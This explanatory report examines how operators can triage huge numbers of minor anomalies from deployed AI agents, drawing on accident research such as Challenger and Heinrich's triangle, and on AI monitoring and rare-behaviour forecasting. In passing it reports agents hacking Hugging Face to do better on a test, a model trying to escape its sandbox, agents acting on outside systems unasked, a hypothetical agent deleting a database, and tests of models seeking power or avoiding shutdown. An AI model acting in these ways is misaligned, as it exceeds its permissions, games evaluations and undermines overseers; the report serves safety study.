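# Reviewing minor anomalies in deployed AI systems at very high event volumes

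## What is a minor anomaly, and why are there so many?

A minor anomaly in a deployed AI system is a small departure from what its operators expected or permitted. For example, a chatbot might reply in the wrong language, a coding assistant might edit a file nobody mentioned, or a booking program might reserve the same room twice and then cancel one reservation. A single anomaly like these is hardly worth discussing, but a large AI service can produce thousands a day, more than its staff could review one by one. Some may matter much more than they seem to, so deciding which ones a person should review is itself a safety problem.

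Much of the volume comes from agents. An agent is an AI model that a developer has connected to tools, such as a web browser, a code editor or a payment system, and that works through a task step by step, using the result of each step to choose the next. Each request from the model to a tool is a tool call. A company that records this activity has to choose whether to count each conversation, each complete agent run or each tool call as one event. An agent run with forty tool calls could therefore count as one event or forty, so readers can interpret a fault rate "per event" only if they know which unit the company used.

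Records also cost money. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) imagine a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities and pull their credit histories. They argue that keeping every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractically expensive. Anything the bank doesn't log never becomes an event that someone could review later.

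### Minor faults, near misses and incidents

An anomaly is any event that departs from what the operator expected or permitted, whether or not harm followed, so the term is very broad.

A malformed tool call is at the harmless end of the range. Suppose an agent is adding an appointment, which requires sending the calendar program a request in a fixed format, and it leaves out the date. The calendar program returns an error, the agent resends the request with the date, and the user loses perhaps a second. This is a minor fault, which is an anomaly whose actual and plausible harm are both small.

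Suppose a user asks an agent to free some disk space, and the agent issues a command to delete the company's customer database. A permission check blocks the command. Nobody loses anything, but only because an administrator had set the agent's permissions correctly. A near miss is an anomaly like this one, which did little or no harm but could plausibly have done serious harm.

An incident is an event, or a linked set of events, that did real harm or crossed an important boundary. The best-known case of 2026 is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets for other developers. According to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated through a message board and hacked the company to try to do better on a cybersecurity test. Considering linked events together matters in a case like this because a single message on the board, read alone, might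 have looked insignificant.

Others define these terms differently. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, reserves "AI incident" for events that lead to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that "could plausibly lead to" such harm is an "AI hazard", and *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) counts near misses as hazards. The OECD kept both definitions in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), which sets out what an incident report should contain. Under the OECD's definitions, an agent that enters an outside system and damages nothing may have caused only a hazard, though most security teams would call it an incident. Journalists tend to use the word even more loosely. Mills reports that AI companies and outside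 researchers are investigating tens of thousands of "incidents", but these include both failed and successful attempts, and most have no known real-world harm. Many would therefore be near misses or minor faults under the definitions above.

### Judging by what happened or by what could have happened

Severity is a rating of how much harm an event did or could have done. Rated by actual harm, the refused deletion belongs at the bottom with the missing date, because neither did any, but rated by potential harm it belongs near the top. Even if their logs are identical, a company that rates by actual harm will therefore call many anomalies minor that a company rating by potential harm would send to a senior engineer the same day.

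Workplace safety has for some time judged events by the harm they could have caused. *Investigating accidents and incidents* (2004), a workbook from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, bases the depth of an investigation on the worst consequence the event could have had and how likely it is to happen again, rather than on the injury that occurred. For example, if a scaffold collapses and nobody is hurt, the employer should rate it as an event that could have killed someone. The workbook's reasoning is that "pure luck" often determines whether an unsafe condition ends in a near miss or an accident. If so, the outcome mostly reflects luck, while the cause, which the employer can fix, is the same in both cases.

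Aviation has a more structured version. ICAO's *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024), guidance from the United Nations agency for civil aviation, describes a method for scoring past events. A reviewer judges what the most credible outcome would have been if the event had escalated into an accident, and how effective the remaining barriers to that accident were. The two answers pick out a cell in a four-by-four grid, with scores from 1 to 2,500, and an event with no actual consequence can still score high. Under this method, the deletion would score lower if a second approval and a nightly backup had stood behind the permission check than if the check had been the only barrier.

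"Most credible" is a weaker standard than the "worst potential" consequence that HSE asks employers to consider, as ICAO points out. The difference is large for AI agents, because an agent with a command line and an internet connection could, with enough bad luck, turn almost any slip into a disaster. A reviewer who asks only for the worst imaginable result will therefore rate nearly everything as severe, which is no help in choosing what to read. The word "plausibly" in the definition of a near miss is there to prevent this, but it also requires judgement. Airlines can draw on decades of accidents to judge what is credible, and ICAO still concedes that some subjectivity remains in judging the barriers. People who rate the behaviour of AI agents have only a few years of cases, and two careful reviewers may well disagree.

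Severity should also be kept separate from visibility. The malformed tool call is trivial but shows up at once as an error, while many worse faults produce no error. For this reason, *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) rates severity, ease of detection and reach separately. One of its cases is the Air Canada chatbot that told a grieving passenger he could claim a bereavement fare after his trip, though the airline had no such policy. The answer was fluent and looked like every other answer in the log, and a tribunal later found the airline liable. Of 36 public incidents that Bajaj could verify, 53% had raised no alert. That percentage needs caution, because the sample is small and cases reach the public record partly because nobody caught them in time. Still, it suggests that a count of logged errors overrepresents faults that trigger errors, which need not be the important ones.

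### Three depths of review

People who say that a company should review every anomaly can mean very different things by "review".

The shallowest form of review is screening, in which a monitor reads the event. A monitor is software, often itself an AI model, that goes through events and marks some of them as possible anomalies. Each mark is a flag, and a flag that goes to a person is an alert. Screening can have several layers. Srikumar and Nguyen describe how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, cut the computing overhead of its "constitutional classifiers", filters that look for policy violations in a model's output, from 23% to about 1%. Anthropic ran a light check on all traffic and a more compute-intensive analysis only on the small share that the check marked as risky.

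The next depth of review is human reading, in which a person opens the event and decides what it is. This can be quick for a missing date and slow for anything that requires judgement. In the bank example, a reviewer of a flagged credit decision has to work out whether the agent's decision was defensible or discriminatory. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that this takes knowledge of banking as well as practice in sorting alerts.

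An investigation goes further and traces the cause. In the most thorough of HSE's four levels, a team of managers, safety advisers and employee representatives works under senior management to find the immediate, underlying and root causes. For the attempted deletion, the immediate cause might be that the agent mistook the database for a temporary file. Someone would then have to find out why it could confuse the two, and then why an agent with a housekeeping task was able to issue the command.

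Whether every anomaly can be reviewed depends on how deep the review goes. Screening every event takes engineering and computing power, which many services can afford. Reading every flag takes staff, and beyond some volume no service could hire enough people. Investigating every anomaly would mean convening a team over each missing date, which hardly anyone would defend once it was put that way. Reviewing every anomaly also requires knowing which events are anomalies, and finding that out means examining all the events at some depth.

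Triage means deciding how deeply to review each event, and in what order. The review budget is the amount of machine or human review available in a given period, and it limits how much review triage can assign.

### How small rates become large counts

The number of anomalies is the anomaly rate times the number of events. Suppose that agents format one in 10,000 tool calls wrongly. A service that handles 10 million agent runs a day, with 20 tool calls in each, makes 200 million calls, and 20,000 of them will be malformed. If its engineers make the fault a hundred times rarer, there will still be 200 malformed calls a day. Growth in traffic can also outweigh a lower fault rate. If a company halves its fault rate while its traffic triples, it ends up with 50% more faults.

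Real figures for agent activity are scarce, and most come from companies or their insiders. Unnamed sources told Mills that Anthropic and other developers each conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs on their models, or more, so even a small percentage of misbehaviour can mean tens of thousands of episodes. Reaching 20,000 episodes in 400,000 runs would take a rate of 5%, which is not very small, so either the rates in some tests are high or the runs number well into the millions. High rates are plausible because some tests are designed to provoke misbehaviour. In one experiment Mills cites, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox, a sealed testing environment, in 1.5% of runs. The model could not solve the task any other way, so that rate should not be applied to ordinary use.

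The other figure comes from OpenAI. Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* reports that the company is going through about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data to establish what its agents did on outside systems without an explicit request, and that it expects the work to take months. The figure is a volume of data rather than a count of events, but it gives some idea of how much material there is to search.

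The kind of work agents do has changed, as well as the amount. According to figures cited by Srikumar and Nguyen, 27% of the tools agents used in November 2024 acted directly, by editing files, running code or moving money, and by February 2026 the share was 65%. A slip that produces only a wrong answer when an agent is looking things up may change something in the world when the agent can act, so more of the anomalies have some potential for harm.

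A hypothetical service illustrates the effect of volume. It handles 10 million agent runs a day, 10 of which are serious. Its monitor is a good one that screens every run, flags 99% of the serious ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. On an average day, it flags 9.9 of the 10 serious runs and nearly 10,000 of the 9,999,990 others, for a total of about 10,010 flags.

| Runs per day, on average | Truly serious | Not serious | Total |
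|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.9 | 10,000 | 10,010 |
| Not flagged | 0.1 | 9,989,990 | 9,989,990 |
| Total | 10 | 9,999,990 | 10,000,000 |

(The larger figures are rounded.)

Recall is the share of true cases that the monitor flags, here 9.9 out of 10, or 99%. The monitor misses the other 0.1 a day, which is one serious run every ten days, or about 36 a year.

Precision, the share of flags that are true cases, is 9.9 out of about 10,010, or roughly 0.1%. The monitor also wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless runs, but the similarity is a coincidence. Nearly all flags in this service are wrong, though people often expect a monitor that wrongly flags so few harmless runs to be right most of the time. "Wrong" here means only that the run was not serious, and many of those 10,000 runs may well contain a real minor fault.

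The reason is the base rate, the share of all runs that are serious, which here is one in a million. There are so many harmless runs that even a tiny fraction of them far outnumbers the ten serious ones. If one run in a thousand were serious instead, the same monitor would flag 9,900 serious runs and about 9,990 harmless ones each day, for a precision of about 50%. To reach 50% at the original base rate, it would have to cut its wrong flags from one harmless run in a thousand to about one in a million.

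A real company could not fill in the whole table, because it doesn't know how many serious runs its monitor missed. In the invented example, about one in a thousand flagged runs is serious, compared with one in a million runs overall. Staff don't see the nearly 10 million unflagged runs, but they still have 10,010 flags to review before the next day's arrive.

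## Why would anyone want to review every anomaly?

The case for reviewing even anomalies that look trivial comes largely from people who study disasters in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and spaceflight. They often found that small faults had come before the disaster, and that someone had noticed them but had not acted on them. A company with 10,010 flags to review each day will be tempted to dismiss the ones that look trivial.

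### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have catastrophic accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, so two or three faults that are harmless on their own can combine in a way no designer foresaw. They are also tightly coupled, so each step sets off the next too quickly for anyone to intervene. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

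If Perrow is right, attention to small faults can at best delay the accident. Researchers at Berkeley were less pessimistic. In the mid-1980s, Roberts, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin began to study how organisations contribute to catastrophes, as Roberts recounts in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. They looked closely at air traffic control, nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers, which are complex and dangerous but rarely have serious accidents. These became known as high-reliability organisations.

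*Organizing for High Reliability* (Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld, 1999) identifies five habits that high-reliability organisations share. The most relevant here is "preoccupation with failure". Staff treat any lapse or near miss as something that may reveal the health of the whole system. This works only if people report their lapses, so the organisations reward them for doing so. The paper mentions an engineer who received champagne for admitting a costly error, and a sailor who earned a commendation for reporting a lost tool, although his report grounded all the aircraft. It also cites a study of hospital nursing units in which the better-led units reported more errors because their nurses felt freer to speak. A low count of reported anomalies can therefore be a sign that people don't feel free to report them.

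A lost tool deserves this much trouble because small errors can coincide. *Managing the Unexpected* (Weick and Sutcliffe, 2007) gives the example of the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed three thousand people at first and more later. Workers had not reinserted a plate that kept water out, several gauges and alarms did not work, the manuals were in a language the staff could not read, and many experienced people had left. A busy plant might operate for months with any one of these problems.

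People who favor reviewing every anomaly mainly cite a fire. In May 2000, a crew in New Mexico lit a controlled burn that was meant to cover 300 acres, but it escaped, destroyed 235 homes and caused $1 billion of damage. The crew's leader had rated the difficulty of the burn on a scale of 1, 2 and 3, when he should have used 1, 3 and 5. The wrong scale was on the internet, and nobody at five federal agencies had noticed. Scored on the correct scale, the same judgements would have meant that the burn needed more people and that he was not qualified to lead it. A week before the fire, the wrong number on a web page would have looked like a minor fault.

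These stories are persuasive, but Weick and Sutcliffe start from the disaster and work backwards. Broken gauges and outdated web pages are common and most lead to nothing, so the stories don't show that small faults predict serious ones. The research on high-reliability organisations has a similar weakness. The researchers chose organisations that already had good records, which makes it hard to separate the effect of their habits from that of their budgets, training or luck. Hospitals have since tried to copy these habits. According to PSNet's *High Reliability* (2019), a primer from a US government health agency, some report fewer falls and infections, but few studies measure the effect on patient safety.

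### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger is the best-known account of what happens when people tolerate anomalies. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Vaughan, a sociologist, uses the term "normalisation of deviance" for the process by which people gradually come to regard a departure from their own standards as normal.

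The fault was in the O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas inside the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Each joint had a primary ring and a backup. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced how both organizations responded when it did.

| Date | What engineers found | What managers did |
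|---|---|---|
| 1977 | In a pressure test, the joint opened slightly when it should have closed | Thiokol kept the design, although a NASA engineer called that option unacceptable |
| November 1981 | On the second flight, gas ate 0.053 inches into a primary ring | Nobody reported it at the top-level review before the next flight |
| February 1984 | Gas damaged two more primary rings | Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches. A test ring had sealed with 0.095 inches missing, so flights continued |
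| January 1985 | On the coldest launch to date, at 53°F, soot got past primary rings | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A primary ring lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup eroded too | NASA's booster manager imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every later flight |

The original standard was that no gas should reach the rings. By 1984 the standard allowed gas to remove up to 0.090 inches from a ring, and by early 1985 managers were relying partly on the backup ring, even though NASA's list of critical parts had warned since 1980 that the backup might not seal. At each step, managers compared the latest damage with what they had accepted last time instead of with the design. The ring that lost 0.171 inches showed that the calculated maximum was not a reliable limit, because Thiokol had calculated it for a ring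 that sealed and this one had not sealed.

Each step looked reasonable because the shuttle had come back, and each anomaly officials tolerated became evidence for tolerating the next. In an appendix to the Presidential Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman observed that they often took an earlier flight without failure as an argument for accepting the same risk again.

Vaughan's *System Effects* describes three ways the warnings lost their force. Some signals were mixed, because a flight with little or no damage might follow one with damage, and the engineers concluded that they had fixed the problem. Others were weak, because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. Thiokol, for example, linked the soot of January 1985 to the worst temperature change in Florida's history. Finally, the signals became routine. The Commission's flight records show heat or gas damage, or signs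 of it, on eight of the nine flights in 1985, and by then ring damage had come to seem normal.

According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan had expected to find misconduct, but the archives showed that NASA had consistently followed a clear decision procedure. That makes her account more worrying for other organisations, because they cannot protect themselves simply by hiring honest people.

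NASA repeatedly reviewed the O-ring problems before the Challenger disaster, which complicates its common use as a case for taking small anomalies seriously. Engineers inspected the rings after each flight, tested them, wrote memos about them and presented them at formal reviews, but each review ended with a reason to fly. The engineers also found that the leak test was part of the cause, because it blew small holes in the protective putty through which hot gas could later reach the rings. NASA and Thiokol knew this and still raised the test pressure, because they wanted to be sure that the joints passed.

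The number of anomalies also played a part. Vaughan points out that the shuttle was an experimental vehicle with anomalies on many parts in every mission, so the damaged rings did not stand out as they do in hindsight. After the accident, NASA set up systems to record all anomalies and follow their trends. Budget cuts later reduced the safety staff, and the trend analysis deteriorated. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, to another fault it had come to accept, foam that broke off the fuel tank. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes Madsen's finding that NASA catalogued near misses better when its leaders stressed safety. Columbia's last flight came in a period when staff reported few near misses.

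### Why a near miss feels like a success

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, found a similar tendency in people who were not responsible for a shuttle launch, so NASA's schedule and budget may not fully explain it. They define a near miss as an event in which chance helped to avert a failure. They hypothesized that people judge such events as successes and so feel safer afterwards.

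In one study, students and people who worked for NASA or its contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failed mission. They rated the manager with the near miss, who had avoided failure by chance, about as highly as the successful one, and both above the one whose mission failed.

Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change what people do. Students ran the daily operations of a simulated vehicle that could damage its wheels, and their payoffs depended on the results. All of them read the same failure data, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. Because the failure data was the same for everyone, Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk that people calculate from the risk that they feel, which the near misses had lowered.

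If something keeps working, it is probably somewhat safer than people feared, but it is easy to overestimate how much safer. According to Feynman, NASA's engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. Before Challenger's last flight, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. That record was almost certain if the managers were right, but it still had a probability of about 79% (0.99^24) if the engineers were right. It was therefore less than 1.3 times as likely under the managers' estimate as under the engineers', which is hardly any evidence for choosing between estimates that differ by a factor of 1,000.

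Whether a near miss makes people complacent depends on how they interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) describes later experiments about hurricanes, a cruise and an oil rig. People who saw a disaster that did not happen took more risk, while those who saw a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. An engineer faces the same choice of interpretation with the agent whose command to delete a customer database ran into a permission check. Filing the event as "blocked by permissions" makes it sound like a success, while "one permission away from losing the database" is more likely to make someone add a second barrier.

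### Applying the idea to AI

*Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) applied this research to AI. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, argues that an AI system and the people around it should together work as a high-reliability organisation wherever a mistake could be catastrophic. He says the AI system should continuously check its own behaviour and the human team's for anomalies, near misses and unexpected side effects. In a later version, *Robust human organizations* (AIhub, 2019), he adds that high-reliability organisations treat a lack of anomalies as a sign that they are not looking hard enough.

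Dietterich also argues that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation cannot be highly reliable. His example is face recognition. Police in South Wales used it at 15 public events to catch 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants, and had 2,451 false alarms. He reports this as a false alarm rate of 91.3%, which is the share of alarms that were wrong (a precision of about 9%), not the share of passers-by who were wrongly matched. He accepts such figures as a consequence of the low threshold police need if they want to miss nobody.

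Dietterich thinks a police force could cope with this by checking every alarm, looking for patterns among the false ones, and continuing to verify the warrants and the photographs. He admits he does not know what procedures the force actually used. His counterexample is a proposal to put face recognition into body cameras. An officer facing someone who may be armed has no time to examine an alarm, and Dietterich finds it hard to imagine any organisation that could fix that.

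Both cases depend on whether someone has time to check the alarm. South Wales had about 179 alarms per event, and roughly one in eleven or twelve was correct, so an officer who checked them would regularly find a wanted person. The invented AI service produces more flags in about six and a half hours than all 15 South Wales events combined, and only one flag in a thousand is a serious run. Although its reviewers are not in a firefight, they may have no more time for each alarm than the officer does.

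### The argument in four premises

Put together, the case for reviewing every anomaly has four premises:

1. Small failures and serious failures share causes.
2. Serious failures are too rare for anyone to learn enough from them alone.
3. Anomalies are few enough for people to study each one.
4. Studying an anomaly leads to a repair.

If all four hold, an operator can learn about serious failures from small ones that do little harm, and skipping any small failure wastes information. The argument fits an aircraft carrier fairly well, because it has few disasters to learn from, a manageable number of lost tools, and a crew with the authority to stop operations and search the deck.

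The first premise does not depend on volume. How often a system runs doesn't change whether a malformed tool call and a deleted database have a common cause, only how easily someone can find out.

The second premise does depend on volume, and growth weakens it. The shuttle programme had completed 24 flights when it lost Challenger. The invented service has 10 serious runs a day, or about 3,650 a year, which is plenty to learn from if its staff can find them. Such a company has less reason to study trivial faults in place of serious ones. But the very worst outcomes, such as an event on the scale of the attack on Hugging Face, may still be so rare that near misses are the only warning.

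Growth undermines the third premise most. High-reliability organisations can follow up each lapse because their staff numbers are roughly proportional to the number of lapses. Nothing maintains that proportion at an AI company, where traffic can double in a few months, faster than the number of trained reviewers can.

The fourth premise is doubtful even at low volume. NASA had years to study the O-ring fault, and it still waived the constraint each time. For AI systems, the obstacle may be finding the cause. In his slides for *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich gave the field a B for detecting anomalies and near misses in autonomous systems and a D for explaining them, because it had "only basic techniques". Those grades predate today's AI agents, but detection is still easier than explanation, because a monitor can flag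 an odd run without anyone knowing why it happened.

High volume also matters to this premise because it reduces the time available for each anomaly. One repair can prevent thousands of repetitions, which is an advantage of software over rocket boosters, but somebody has to find the fault and have the authority to fix it. A reviewer with thirty seconds per flag can do little more than decide whether the event looks like others that turned out fine. NASA's managers made much the same comparison before each launch, though they had far more time.

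## Do small faults predict serious failures?

The argument for reviewing every anomaly rests on the premise that small and serious failures share causes. If an agent omits the date from a calendar request for the same reason it might one day delete a customer database, the omission is worth investigating. But if the causes are unrelated, fixing every malformed request would not make the database any safer. Safety researchers have debated this premise since 1931, mostly using data on injured workers.

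### Heinrich's triangle

Herbert Heinrich, who worked in insurance, wanted employers to act on accidents that hurt nobody. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) he estimated that of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a disabling injury. Safety managers usually draw this ratio as a triangle with the disabling injury at the top. Many of them took it to mean that preventing small accidents will prevent serious ones in proportion.

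Heinrich's evidence was weak. According to Wright's doctoral thesis, *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* (2002), Heinrich started from insurance claims for disabling injuries and estimated how many similar mishaps had done less harm. His claim that major and minor accidents share causes rested on about 50,000 accident reports. He assigned each accident a single cause, such as poor discipline or faulty instruction, and apparently did all the sorting himself, with nobody to check it. The mix of causes looked much the same for major injuries, minor injuries and accidents without injury.

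Later editions of the book left this analysis out, and in the 1980 edition co-authors Dan Petersen and Nestor Roos rejected its conclusion. By then they had national figures, in which electricity accounted for 13% of deaths and permanent total disabilities but hardly any of the milder injuries. Handling materials accounted for 25% of temporary disabilities but only 6% of deaths and permanent total disabilities.

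Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, argues that companies that rely on Heinrich's ratio misdirect their effort, particularly when they want to prevent serious injuries. Nobody can check the original calculation, because Heinrich's files no longer exist. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* describes how Taubitz, global safety director of General Motors in the late 1980s, and his colleagues noticed that the hazards that killed workers were unrelated to those that caused sprains and strains. Senior managers were hard to persuade, because they believed in the triangle and expected deaths to disappear along with minor injuries.

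The Deepwater Horizon oil rig is a well-known case of a low injury count giving false comfort. Loud (2016) recounts in *Major Risk* that the rig had gone seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work. On the day it exploded, several executives were on board to congratulate the crew on its safety record. One rig can't refute a statistical claim, but those executives evidently learned nothing about the state of the well from a count of slips and cuts.

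### A stable ratio does not imply a shared cause

Wright argues that both sides in this dispute have confused two claims, either of which can be true without the other. The first is that small and serious accidents occur in a stable ratio, so their numbers rise and fall together. The second, which researchers call the common-cause hypothesis, is that both have the same kinds of causes.

Suppose agents omit dates because the calendar tool's description is confusing, and delete data because they have too many permissions. Both faults occur more often as traffic grows, so the ratio between them may stay constant for months. If an engineer then rewrites the description, the agents will stop omitting dates but continue deleting data.

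Wright uses a level crossing to show that minor and fatal incidents can share causes without occurring in a stable ratio. A car may end up in a train's path because the driver tried to beat the train or because the warning lights failed. The number of deaths depends on other things, such as the train's speed and the number of passengers. If the railway ran faster trains, more of these incidents would be fatal, although their causes would be the same.

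The ratio varies between kinds of work. Frank Bird analysed 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies and found 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 harmless incidents for each serious injury. Accidents involving railway maintenance workers hardly fit a triangle, because a train usually either misses a worker or kills them.

*Heinrich's pyramid and occupational safety* (2018) tested whether the ratio is stable within an industry, using 28 months of data on more than 50,000 companies in Chile. The proportions changed when the accident rate fell, so the ratio is not a statistical law. But the change was so small that minor accidents were still useful for forecasting a firm's overall safety.

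Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, studied more than 25,000 U.S. mining establishments. ISHN's *The safety triangle* reports that when they ranked injuries by working days lost, the effect declined steadily as the injuries became milder. This pattern disappeared when they used the mining regulator's own severity categories. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), a follow-up using the same regulator's data, concluded that less severe incidents at a mine can predict deaths there in a later year, though with significant caveats.

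These results support Heinrich more than his critics might expect, but they concern the numbers of accidents and don't show whether minor and serious accidents have the same causes. A badly managed mine may have many crushed fingers and many roof collapses for different reasons. The decline in the effect is also discouraging for anyone who hopes to learn from trivial faults, because most anomalies in an AI service correspond to the mildest injuries in the mines, or to events that no mine would record.

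Even a strong statistical link between small faults and serious failures may be little help in choosing which runs to read. Suppose that 20,000 of the hypothetical service's 10 million daily runs contain a malformed tool call, and that these include five of the ten serious runs. A run with a malformed call would be 250 times as likely to be serious as an average run, but only one in 4,000 of these runs would be serious.

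### Do accidents and near misses have the same causes?

To test the common-cause hypothesis directly, researchers have to compare the causes of minor and serious incidents. Wright did this with 240 incidents at one British railway company, of which 17 had killed or injured someone, 25 had caused damage and 198 were near misses. She assigned 750 causes to these incidents from a list of 21, which included lapses of attention, inadequate training and communication problems. Investigators had looked harder at the serious accidents and found more causes for each one, so Wright compared each cause's share of all causes at each level of severity instead of its raw count.

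Only three of the 21 causes differed significantly, and all three were more common in the serious accidents. Mistakes from a lack of knowledge made up 10.2% of the causes in cases of death or injury and 2.3% in near misses. For problems with procedures, the shares were 16.6% and 6.9%, and for inadequate training they were 7.7% and 0.7%. Wright concluded that the results gave the hypothesis "qualified support".

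A score of 18 out of 21 makes the support look stronger than it is. The 17 most serious accidents produced only 78 causes, an average of fewer than four for each item on the list, so the test could detect only large differences. Wright also sorted the causes into four broad groups and found no significant difference in any of them, but she used a stricter threshold than the usual 5% to allow for the number of tests. Two of the four groups would have differed significantly at 5%. One of these was technical causes, which made up about 14% of the causes of near misses and 5% of the causes of deaths and injuries.

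Some of the differences may also come from how people investigated. Managers led the inquiries into serious accidents, while drivers reported some of the near misses confidentially. Wright suggests that managers look for faults in training and procedures, and that drivers may not recognise gaps in their own knowledge. An AI company would face a similar problem if engineers investigated its incidents thoroughly while an automated system assigned causes to its minor faults.

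Other railway studies followed. *Near Miss Versus Accident Causation in the UK Rail Industry* (Wright and van der Schaaf, 2005) compared accidents and near misses at one British company. *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007) examined Dutch cases in which a train passed a signal at danger, and found the same pattern of causes in accidents and near misses. This confirmation is useful, but it comes from the same industry and some of the same researchers.

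In a 1998 study that Wright reviews, Kaplan, Battles and Mercer compared the causes of near misses and actual events among 371 errors in blood transfusion. They grouped the errors by how much harm each did or could have done. The causes of near misses and actual events did not differ significantly among errors that could hurt a patient, but they did differ among errors with no actual or potential ill effects. The study is far from conclusive, because it used only broad categories of cause and a very strict test for differences, but it suggests that a near miss may share causes with serious accidents even where a trivial error does not.

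### Near misses on the road

Crashes at any one junction are rare, so road engineers may wait years for enough of them to study. Some researchers therefore watch traffic and count conflicts, which are occasions when two vehicles nearly collide. They can also measure how close the vehicles came. Wright cites van der Horst's finding that a time to collision of 1.5 seconds separates normal driving from critical situations fairly well.

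Conflicts can be a poor guide to crashes, however. In 1991 Brown compared 665 conflicts that observers counted over three days with 378 crashes at the same place over the previous five years. Left turns accounted for 142 of the crashes (38%), but the observers saw very few conflicts on left turns. An engineer who relied on the conflicts would have overlooked left turns.

Wright objects that Brown compared kinds of manoeuvre rather than causes, so his figures can't refute the common-cause hypothesis. Three days is also a short observation period. But the mismatch still matters to anyone who uses near misses to decide where to look, because the most frequent kind of near miss may not be the kind that most often ends in a crash.

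### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Researchers can repeat the same situation with a language model as often as they like, which they can't do on a road. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used such repetition to estimate how a model will behave over far more queries than anyone can test.

A single answer shows only whether the model misbehaved that time. If researchers send the same query 10,000 times and get three dangerous answers, they can estimate that the query has a 0.03% chance of producing one. Jones and colleagues call this the query's elicitation probability, *p*. An ordinary test would probably have marked the query as safe. Their method uses these small probabilities to forecast the largest one that will turn up in a much bigger set of queries:

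1. Estimate *p* for each query in a small test.
2. Convert each *p* to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which is higher for riskier queries.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*, where *S*(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. The slope *a* is negative, because fewer queries reach the higher scores.
4. For a deployment of *n* queries, find the score that only one query in *n* should exceed. Setting *S*(ψ) to 1/*n* gives ψ = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*.
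5. Convert that score back into a probability, *p* = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

(The paper prints the formula in step 4 with −*b* in place of +*b*, which does not follow from the line in step 3.)

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values follow one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume these scores follow the Gumbel pattern, which gives an approximately straight line at the high end.

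As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability *p* of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a *p* of at least 0.1%. Between those two points, −log *p* falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. If this trend continues, it falls by another quarter each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

| Number of queries | −log *p* | Forecast for the riskiest query |
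|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 5.4% |
| 10,000,000 | 2.19 | 11% |

The riskiest query in the test elicits misbehavior in about one in a thousand attempts, while the riskiest of 10 million would do so in about one in nine. Risk can also add up across many queries even if none is that risky. If each of 10 million queries had a one in 10 million chance of a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one such answer would be about 63%.

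Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of cases, compared with 72% across all their settings. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores did so 72% of the time. This difference is important because a low estimate may persuade a developer to release an unsafe model.

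The forecasts' average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, though, and the average absolute error was less than two percentage points.

Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They varied the model's standing instructions and gave it multiple-choice questions. When no instruction in the small test had made the bad choice more likely than not, the forecasts were wrong by 14 percentage points on average. They acknowledge that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in practice.

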